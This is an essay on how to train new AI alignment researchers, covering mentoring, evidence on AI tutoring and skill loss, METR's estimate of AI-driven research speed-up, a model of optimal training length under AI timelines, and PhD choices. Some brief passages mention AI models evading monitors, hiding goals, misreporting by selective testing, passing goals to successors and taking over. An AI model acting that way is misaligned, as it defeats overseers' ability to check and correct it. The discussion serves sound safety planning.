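The people in charge were older. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, was 38 when the laboratory opened in 1943, and Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, was 36. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who took over the work on explosives in 1944, was 43. Enrico Fermi joined the same year at 42, and Niels Bohr was 58 when he first came to advise. Richard Feynman arrived at 24 and soon led a group, but he worked under Bethe, who had held a doctorate for about 15 years.

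These leaders were already experienced, though they would seem young in a modern physics department. Many of the top scientists were immigrants, including refugees from Europe, and the laboratory's historian stresses their importance in an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory. War and persecution had made an extraordinary group of experienced people available to one project, which is unlikely to happen for alignment.

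The laboratory could also divide its problem into parts. Some groups measured how uranium and plutonium released neutrons, others calculated how much material a bomb needed, and others worked out how to bring that material together fast enough. A young physicist could make an excellent measurement without understanding explosives, because the people using it knew exactly which number they needed.

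Experience at the top mattered most when the plan failed. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the new reactors would start its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. That August, Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a harder design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Hundreds of people changed their work because a few leaders understood the whole project well enough to see that the change was necessary. The laboratory successfully tested the new design less than a year later.

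Alignment is probably harder to divide into parts than the bomb was. Researchers don't agree on what the parts are, and every part might pass its own tests while the AI behaves badly once it becomes more capable. For example, a monitoring system might catch every deceptive answer from today's models but miss those from a model that has learned how the monitor works. There is also no equivalent of the Trinity test that is both safe and decisive for an AI much more capable than its makers. The Los Alamos pattern fits jobs such as building evaluations, where a leader can specify and check each part, but it is a much weaker guide to finding new methods.

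### Making supervisors go further

Alignment organisations already use several arrangements that save supervisors' time. The clearest example is employing research managers, as MATS does. A supervisor with ten spare hours a week, for example, can guide two juniors if each needs five hours. If a research manager takes over three of each junior's five hours, the supervisor can guide five juniors. Dividing the hours this way should do less harm than giving each junior less time, provided the supervisor keeps the hours that need her judgement.

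Research managers are in short supply too. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that openings outside research often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements, while research openings often attract dozens of qualified people. The evidence is anecdotal, and the post was written by people who run programmes to fix this shortage. If they are right, training a hundred good research managers might help young researchers more than adding another hundred fellowship places.

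Supervisors can also share juniors or guide them in groups. Some mentors at MATS supervise fellows jointly, so a fellow can get help when one mentor is away or doesn't know the answer. In the winter of 2024–25, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one the summer before. Fellows in a group can teach each other techniques and learn from each other's mistakes. MATS also considers ratings from fellows and research managers when it decides how many fellows a returning mentor should have, which should help it notice when a mentor has taken on too many.

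A senior researcher who has no time to mentor can still help choose mentors. The 12 advisers who rated applicants for MATS influenced the training of 77 fellows without meeting them every week. Several people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow, covering judgement, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare candidates without each having to find out how much supervision a person needs.

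Pairing juniors with career switchers is the least developed of these arrangements. Some programmes bring in experienced people. For example, *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists an associate professor of public administration among the senior fellows. But experienced and younger people on the same programme don't necessarily work on projects together.

A team might deliberately pair a 24-year-old who knows the current models and tools with a 45-year-old psychologist who has designed experiments for twenty years. The psychologist could spot a missing comparison before the junior wasted a month on the experiment, and the junior could explain why a model's answers change when someone rewords the prompt. They may not know which alignment questions are worth asking, so an experienced alignment researcher would have to help them choose one and check their progress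 every week or two. That researcher could probably supervise several such pairs in the time it takes to supervise two beginners closely.

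## Whether AI tools shorten the path to expertise

AI might ease the shortage of supervisors by doing some of their explaining and checking. It can teach newcomers a skill faster, do the part of a job they haven't learned, or take over the routine tasks on which juniors used to practise. The first two are easy to confuse because someone who hands work to AI may produce as good a paper as someone who learns from it, without becoming more expert.

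### AI as a tutor

The largest recent trial of AI tutoring, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), had encouraging results. It tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. It randomly assigned each student to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour on a video call with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test with different questions.

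Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or up to two more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.6 points less than students with a human tutor, with a plausible range from 2.2 points less to 1.0 point more. One of the 13 AI tutors cost less than seven cents a session, while the researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour.

The second test came immediately after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much students remembered later. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured this with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards. The students who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 7.2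 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

The gain seemed to depend on how students used AI. Most asked it to explain things, and they kept much of their advantage. Fewer than ten had it do the writing, and graders rated their first essays far above the others. A week later, writing without AI, these students did no better than those who had never had it. This comparison is weak because the group was so small and its members chose to use AI that way. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered people towards using AI as a tutor. In four of them, those people scored higher on later tests.

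Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Ordinary access to it raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then did 17% worse on an exam than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

A new alignment fellow could therefore probably learn linear algebra or the workings of a neural network faster with AI, and without using a mentor's time. These are subjects with known answers, like those in the trials. No trial has tested whether AI can teach someone to choose a good research problem.

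### When AI does what a person has not learned

Programming trials are closer to fellows' daily work, and their results are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those who used AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that people who asked questions and tried to understand the answers kept more of what they learned than people who delegated the work, though they too had chosen their own approach.

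In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a trial with 55 participants, the group with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, and the group without it scored 69%. But the group without AI did better on a quiz about what they had learned, both immediately and later. Just after the session, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI.

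These results don't really contradict the tutoring trials. Contractor and Reyes told students they would have to show what they had learned, and gave both groups the same limited time. The engineers had to get code working, which AI could do without their understanding it. Fellows are usually more like the engineers, because they have 12 weeks to produce a result.

The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial lost the most in the skill they would need to notice the AI's mistakes. Fellows may not need to write code alone, since AI will still be available, but someone has to catch the errors. If a fellow's program accidentally tests a model on examples from its training data, for instance, the results will look excellent, and the error will be found only if someone is suspicious enough to investigate.

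AI also makes it harder for mentors and employers to judge a fellow's ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles on their own, then with AI available, then on their own again. They did better with AI than they did alone afterwards. A good paper from a fellowship is therefore weaker evidence of the fellow's own ability than it was in 2022.

Tests without AI might help identify who is really learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such difference among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The study can't show that AI caused the slower progress, since people who are struggling may turn to AI more. Still, a mentor could learn a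 good deal in half an hour by asking a fellow to explain an experiment and predict what would happen if one part of it changed.

### Fewer routine tasks for juniors

If AI does the simple work, employers may hire fewer people to learn on it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers. After adjusting for changes affecting whole firms, it found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

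Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern in data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors, while their senior staff kept growing. Neither study is an experiment, and technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt new graduates even without AI. But AI probably contributed to the decline, since it was concentrated among juniors in the jobs AI does best.

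There's no comparable study of alignment organisations, which are still growing fast. They could keep hiring juniors but stop giving them the work they used to learn from. For example, a junior might once have spent a week reading 500 conversations to find out when a model deceives its user. An AI system can now label the conversations in minutes. The junior gets a table of results but never sees the 30 strange cases that didn't fit any label, one of which might have been the most interesting thing in the data.

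AI could also give juniors more practice at the harder parts of research. If an experiment that took two weeks now takes two days, a fellow can see the results of 30 experiments in a 12-week programme instead of six. A fellow who writes down a prediction before each one would get five times as much feedback on their judgement. This would help only with questions that a quick experiment can answer, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does. But the possibility is a good reason not to assume that losing routine work must slow learning.

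### Whether AI helps beginners or experts more

A study of customer-support staff suggests that AI helps beginners most (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). With an AI assistant, staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced resolved around 30% more, while the best staff gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on what good staff already knew.

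Contractor and Reyes cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who found that after using an AI assistant, senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own, but juniors did not. Perhaps the seniors could recognise which suggestions were worth remembering.

Evidence from science is more limited. *Translating AI into scientific impact* used about 12.8 million papers outside computer science to examine who gains from drawing on AI research. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a paper's references that were to AI papers was associated with about 5.6% more citations if the first author was early-career and about 4.6% more if the first author was senior. Citing at least one AI paper was associated with slightly more citations for senior authors and slightly fewer for early-career authors. These differences are very small, and a scientist can cite AI papers without using an AI tool.

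In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the writing itself to estimate how much of the text AI had substantially changed in 144,930 articles from PLoS and Nature journals. Articles with more AI-changed text tended to come from teams with a lower average academic age. These teams also tended to be smaller, though the evidence for this was weaker in the Nature journals.

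AI may be letting young scientists manage without senior colleagues, but it is at least as likely that young scientists are more willing to let AI edit their prose. Writing in a second language may also affect the program's estimates of AI use. So the study provides little evidence about who can now do better research.

The results for support staff and lawyers suggest that beginners catch up when someone already knows the right answer and AI can pass it on. Experienced people gain more when AI offers several plausible answers and they have to choose. If so, AI should help a new alignment researcher a great deal with running a standard test and much less with deciding what to test.

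### How far one researcher's reach can extend

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, translated a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

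Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project in 2024 that he expected to take years. The agents finished first. They followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard was using a more modern proof, as he explained in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

Peng's experience mattered. His group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of what others had done. Peng's platform, Prove2Me, solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent could find a piece that was ready to work on. Peng's main contribution was organising the agents, which supplied most of the mathematics.

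By November the agents could do much of the organising too. A team of 1,000, using a newer model, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the September proof, which was a much better starting point than Peng had. Even so, a skill that seemed essential in September was largely unnecessary two months later, and people who spend two years learning to manage AI agents may find the skill much less useful by the time they finish.

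Very experienced people can clearly do more with such agents than before, and so can fairly inexperienced people, provided the result is easy to check. To trust the 13-million-line proof, a mathematician needed only to confirm that the final statement and its definitions expressed Fermat's theorem, because the computer checked the rest. A bright student with the same agents could in principle have produced an equally trustworthy proof. Some alignment problems are of this kind, such as proving that security software can't leak a password. But a computer can't check the answers to most alignment problems, such as whether a model is honest.

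### What AI does in alignment research

AI systems already carry out parts of alignment audits, which are investigations of how a model behaves and why. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that investigated a model researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, which rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Three of four human teams had succeeded in an earlier version of the exercise. Today's models are far stronger than those of mid-2025, so the agent's success rates would probably be much higher now.

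Petri, a tool released by Anthropic in October 2025, automates a more routine part of the work. A researcher describes a worry in a sentence or two, for example that a model might help cover up fraud. One AI system then invents a situation, plays the people in it and talks to the model being tested. Another scores the conversation. Building such a test by hand could once have taken a junior researcher weeks.

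AI also monitors other AI. In the November Fermat run, 1,000 agents did more in 28.7 hours than any human team could have read. A classifier checked every command before an agent could carry it out, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards.

The best evidence on how much AI tools speed up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

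METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

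A doubling of progress implies that each researcher has sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training runs hadn't caused the acceleration, so Cotra assumes that the search for better methods must have become two to three times as fast. That search needs researchers' labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. If the two are equally important, the speed of the search is

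$$r\propto\sqrt{L\,C}$$

A company needs four times as much labour to double $r$ with the same $C$, and nine times as much to triple it. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that $C$ probably didn't stay the same. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. His similar formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so making the search 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only 3 times if it doubles. He concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Even so, researchers would have become far more productive in a single year.

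METR's estimate rests on benchmark scores, and benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't measure how much alignment research has sped up. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. Alignment researchers at the company presumably use the same tools as their colleagues. If the tools help them less because their questions are vaguer, alignment research will fall further behind the systems it studies.

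So far, this fits Africa's view that AI would take over well-specified work first and the choice of questions later, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last.

### Who can judge the results

Some people conclude that training more alignment researchers has become a poor investment. A fellow who starts in January 2027 may not work independently until 2028, and by then AI may do everything the fellow has learned to do. The money could buy more computing power instead. AI agents can also share knowledge instantly, whereas each new person has to learn it from scratch. This argument would be very hard to answer if alignment consisted of problems like the Fermat proof.

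The usual reply is that someone must judge what the AI produces. An agent might report a new monitor that catches 99% of a model's deceptive actions. A computer can confirm that the code ran and that the percentage is right, but it can't easily determine whether the examples of deception were realistic, or whether a more capable model would deceive people in some other way. The agent may also have tried 40 versions of the test and reported only the one that worked. A competent reader would ask about all of these things, but a beginner might be impressed by the result and not ask.

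AI can shift most of a researcher's time from producing results to checking them. If a result takes 30 hours to produce and 5 to check, a researcher who works 35 hours a week finishes one a week and spends a seventh of the time checking. If AI cuts production to one hour, the researcher can finish nearly six a week, but checking takes five-sixths of the time. Speeding up production further would add little, while halving the checking time would raise the weekly total from about six results to ten.

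The other way to save time is to check less, and scientists already seem to be producing papers faster than others can review them. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where many researchers post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that the total rose to 42,152 in October.

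arXiv's moderators do only a light check, not a full review, and they still couldn't keep up. The figures don't prove that the average paper has got worse, and some of the growth would have happened without AI. But alignment relies heavily on work that people post online before anyone has reviewed it, so it has the same problem with fewer experienced readers.

Researchers can also be mistaken about how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Even the lower figures may be too high. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously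 since then, but people are probably no better at estimating their own productivity.

AI can also do some of the judging. One model can look for errors in another's work, repeat the experiment with different data, or argue against the conclusion while a human listens to both sides. This will save a great deal of time, and it weakens the claim that every result needs a human expert. The difficulty particular to alignment is that it is risky to rely on models to judge whether models of the same kind can be trusted, because they may share blind spots or reasons to mislead. Somebody still has to judge at least a sample of results without the AI reviewer to find out how often it is wrong.

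People may not learn to judge results just by working alongside AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged more accurately with AI's help, but their accuracy before receiving that help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. A programme training good judges would need to have fellows assess some results alone first, including a few with errors planted by a mentor, and then show them what they had missed.

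The reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower kind of training than people sometimes claim. It is a strong reason to keep experienced researchers, to free them from work that AI can do, and to recruit people from other fields who are good at finding flaws in experiments. It supports training beginners only if they can become competent judges while judges are still needed. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to produce papers faster would increase the number of papers that others have to read.

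## How long to train when time is limited

A newcomer who trains for longer can do better work but has less time left to do it. If advanced AI is only a few years away, each extra year of training uses a large share of the remaining time. The right length of training depends on how much time is left and on how quickly people learn, both in training and at work.

### Jones's model of the choice

Jones set out this choice in *Age and Great Invention* to explain why innovators train for as long as they do. He assumed that highly motivated people pick the training time, $E$, that maximises what they contribute over a whole career:

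$$\max_E\int_E^T f(E)\,g(a)\,da$$

Here $f(E)$ is the value of $E$ years of training to a person's research. Everything else that affects their work at age $a$, such as natural ability and health, goes into $g(a)$. The person produces nothing while training and then works until time $T$. In Jones's model, $T$ is the person's death. For someone who expects advanced AI soon, $T$ could be the date it arrives, if human research is worth nothing after that.

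At the best training time, the two sides of this equation are equal:

$$f'(E)\int_E^T g(a)\,da=f(E)\,g(E)$$

The left side is the gain from a little more training, which makes all of the person's remaining work slightly better. The right side is the work they could have done in that time. The gain is larger early on because beginners learn quickly and have more years left to use what they learn. A person should stop training when another year of it would add less than the work they could do in that year.

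For a worked example, suppose that ability stays constant and that

$$f(E)=1-e^{-E/4}$$

Under this formula, someone with no training can do nothing useful. Their productivity rises to 22% of a fully trained researcher's after one year, 39% after two, and 63% after four, with each year adding less than the one before.

If five years remain, a person who trains for one year and works for four produces as much as a fully trained researcher would in 0.88 years. Training for two years raises that to 1.18, but training for three lowers it to 1.06 because only two years of work are left. The best training time is about 2.2 years. It falls to about 1.4 years if three years remain, and rises to about 3.8 if ten remain and 7.6 if thirty do.

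These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how quickly alignment researchers learn, and the 4 in the formula is made up. But the example shows that a near deadline is a poor reason to skip training altogether. With three years left, the person should still spend nearly half of that time learning, compared with a quarter if thirty years are left.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose it has the same chance of arriving each year, about 18%, so that the average wait is five years. The best training time is then about 3.2 years, a year longer than if the person knew that exactly five years remained.

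The difference comes from the roughly one-in-seven chance that more than ten years remain, because a well-trained person could do a great deal of work in that time. If only a short time remains, they would produce little whatever they did, so they lose less by still being in training.

The longer plan also carries nearly a one-in-two chance that AI arrives before the person has done any work. Training for 2.2 years instead cuts that risk to just over one in three and lowers expected output by only about 6%. Someone who badly wants to contribute at least something could reasonably choose the shorter plan.

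The calculations above treat a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Early work may be worth more, because the field is small now and will probably grow. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, the best training time falls from 3.2 years to about 1.9.

### A fixed minimum, and learning on the job

The smooth curve in the example assumes that even a little training is useful. Jones also describes a simpler case in which people must master a set of basics before they can contribute anything, so $f(E)$ is flat at first and then jumps. In that case, everyone who trains should stop exactly at the jump. A deadline can make training pointless, but it doesn't change how long training should last.

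If Jones's average starting age of about 31 reflects knowledge that every researcher needs, the median MATS fellow is still about four years too young to have it. With only three years left, that fellow would not be ready in time and would do better to help in another way.

Alignment as a whole doesn't seem to require a fixed minimum of training, since fellows publish useful papers within a year. A minimum is more plausible for particular jobs, such as proving a theorem, where knowing half of the necessary mathematics doesn't let someone do half of the work.

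People also learn by working, which shortens the best training time. If they learn as fast on the job as in a course, they have no reason to delay starting work. The table shows the best training time in years if they learn half as fast on the job, alongside the earlier cases.

| Years remaining | Learning only in training | Fixed minimum of four years | Work teaches half as fast as training |
|---|---|---|---|
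| 3 | 1.4 | Too late | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 4 | 2.7 |

In the last column, the best training time varies by only about two years, even though the time remaining ranges from three years to thirty. So a newcomer who can get a job with a good supervisor needn't worry much about exactly when advanced AI will arrive, but the date matters more for one whose only offer is a job that teaches nothing.

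### The newest forecasts

The detailed forecast with the shortest timelines is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, 2026. Its forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

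The AI Futures Project, which makes these forecasts, had changed its mind quickly. In August it had reported that its timelines were only slightly shorter than before, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, put a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. Under even the group's most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

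Other people have shortened their timelines too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. In March, he had written only that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends.

A panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May is at the other extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert's best guess was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, people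 with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047.

The panel answered months before METR's report, and forecasters like these have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most to gain from hype, were slightly too optimistic but came closest. This track record is a good reason to give 2050 less weight, although forecasters who were wrong about 18 months of progress could still be right about the next 20 years.

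There are also good reasons to doubt 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or business to beat the experts in those fields, and collecting those data could take years. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thought in July that AI research could plausibly be fully automated in 2028, but that a slower path into the mid-2030s was still a real possibility. One of his reasons was that companies train models mainly on tasks a computer can check, and nobody outside the companies knows how much this improves the models' performance on messier tasks.

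Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, thinks such disagreement should make everyone less certain. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord published this in March and gave the same median in July, so his figures also predate METR's report.

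The gap between these forecasts arises partly because they concern different kinds of AI, but it is still large enough to change how long someone should train. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is a 50% chance by the end of 2027. If the yearly risk this implies stayed constant, the best training time in the example would be about 1.3 years, close to the 9 to 15 months that most MATS fellows spend. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance within five years, which implies about 7.5 years of training if we ignore retirement. If people learn half as fast at work as in training, the best training times fall to 0.6 and 2.2 years.

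### Whether to start a PhD

People disagree most strongly about training time when it comes to doctorates, which take three to seven years depending on the country. Someone who applies in December 2026 would normally start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2030 and 2034.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, thinks early-career people in AI safety undervalue the PhD. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads, who set a direction and get others to follow it. In his view, many complaints about PhDs apply to any long period of open-ended research, which future leads need anyway. But he doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles, and he advises people who want to become excellent at running experiments to work as engineers on a great team instead.

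*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (Chughtai, 2024) makes a more cautious case, aimed at people who have finished a fellowship and have no firm plans. PhD students test their own ideas and learn which ones fail, which is how research judgement develops. They also have steadier funding than independent researchers on short grants. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks, and applicants who get an offer can decide almost a year later whether to accept it. Students can also leave if something better comes up, but this may upset their supervisor. Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD before helping found Apollo Research.

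That delay is more useful now than when Chughtai wrote. By September 2027, someone who applies this month will know much more about whether the shortest forecasts were right. If AI is already replacing researchers by then, they can turn the place down, and will have lost only a few weeks and some application fees.

By contrast, *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises against one for people who mainly want skills or credibility. Degrees matter little in machine learning and AI safety, so people can prove their ability by doing good work. A manager at a company or non-profit usually checks in more often than a PhD supervisor, who may have many students and know little about any one student's topic. Neel Nanda is the obvious example of someone who succeeded without a PhD, and he joked about the five years this saved him. The post concedes that finding a great mentor matters more than the type of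 institution.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues that people differ so much in how well a doctorate suits them that finding the right path can easily matter more than matching it to a median forecast of AI timelines. The adviser says that PhDs can be very hard emotionally as well as intellectually, and that many people shouldn't do one however much time remains. The adviser agrees that very short timelines make a PhD look worse, partly because it is harder to work on the most advanced models at a university, and thinks it is a mistake to start one without first checking whether a suitable job is available straight away.

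Much of this disagreement depends on what the student works on. A student who works on alignment from the first month under a good supervisor is mostly learning on the job, and the deadline matters fairly little. But one who spends four years on an unrelated subject is training in Jones's sense and produces nothing for alignment in that time.

Some defenders reply that even this could be worthwhile, because the best research is worth many times more than average research. Suppose that a five-year PhD triples the value of everything a person does afterwards. If they produce nothing useful during the PhD, it increases the total value of their work only if more than seven and a half years remain when they start. If they do half as much useful work during the PhD as they would have done in a job, the threshold falls to six and a quarter years. Tripling is optimistic, though. Sinatra and colleagues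 found that physicists' papers didn't get better with experience, although learning to lead a research programme might add value that doesn't show up in citations to a person's own papers.

Starting a PhD in 2027 looks like a mistake for most people who already have a good alignment job, unless they are fairly confident that timelines are long. It looks much better for someone whose alternative is a series of short grants with no supervisor, or who wants to do theory.

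### Whether work after advanced AI still counts

Alignment work could remain useful after advanced AI arrives, though the examples so far have assumed that it becomes worthless that day. Wiblin notes that if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, the pace of progress might only double, because the company would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress might also become 10 or 20 times as fast, and nobody knows which will happen. If the pace only doubled, people could have years to study the new systems and correct mistakes.

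Ord gives another reason in an interview, Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. It might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the role, to gain the experience a senior role requires. People with that experience would remain useful in the meantime.

But late work may come after the most important decisions. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Ord similarly worries that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could pass them on to the next model it designs. Researchers who finished training a year later would then face a much harder problem.

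The value of alignment work therefore probably falls sharply when advanced AI arrives, but not to zero. If AI arrives in exactly five years, and each year of work for the following 25 years is worth a tenth as much as a year before it, the best training time rises from 2.2 years to about 3.0. The people who can still contribute after AI arrives are likely to be those with the best judgement, which is another reason for some people to train longer.

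### Spreading people across timelines

The best plan for one newcomer may not be the best for the field. If every newcomer followed the 3.2-year plan, none of them would do alignment work until 2030. If they all took the first available job instead, in 2035 the field might have many people who can run experiments but too few who can lead.

Ord therefore recommends a portfolio, in which different people prepare for different dates. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, but that people already working on AI risk may do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as doing PhDs and training promising students. The risk that AI comes first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still clearly better. He guesses that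 people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

The first commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. They put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. They thought work has more influence if AI comes soon, because the danger is greater and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. They also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while the reverse is less often true.

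Someone who joins a good team now will keep learning if powerful AI is 15 years away, but someone halfway through an unrelated PhD will have little to offer if it arrives in two. METR's report also makes short timelines seem more likely, so most newcomers should probably aim to be useful within about a year.

A minority should still train for longer. The best candidates are people unusually suited to theory or to leading research, and very young people who couldn't get a good alignment job yet. Universities can supervise many of them, so they would take less time from the field's few experienced researchers. They would also be valuable if governments or companies agreed to pause AI development, as Lifland and colleagues want. A pause would give alignment researchers more time, and the field would then need people who had spent the previous years preparing to lead.
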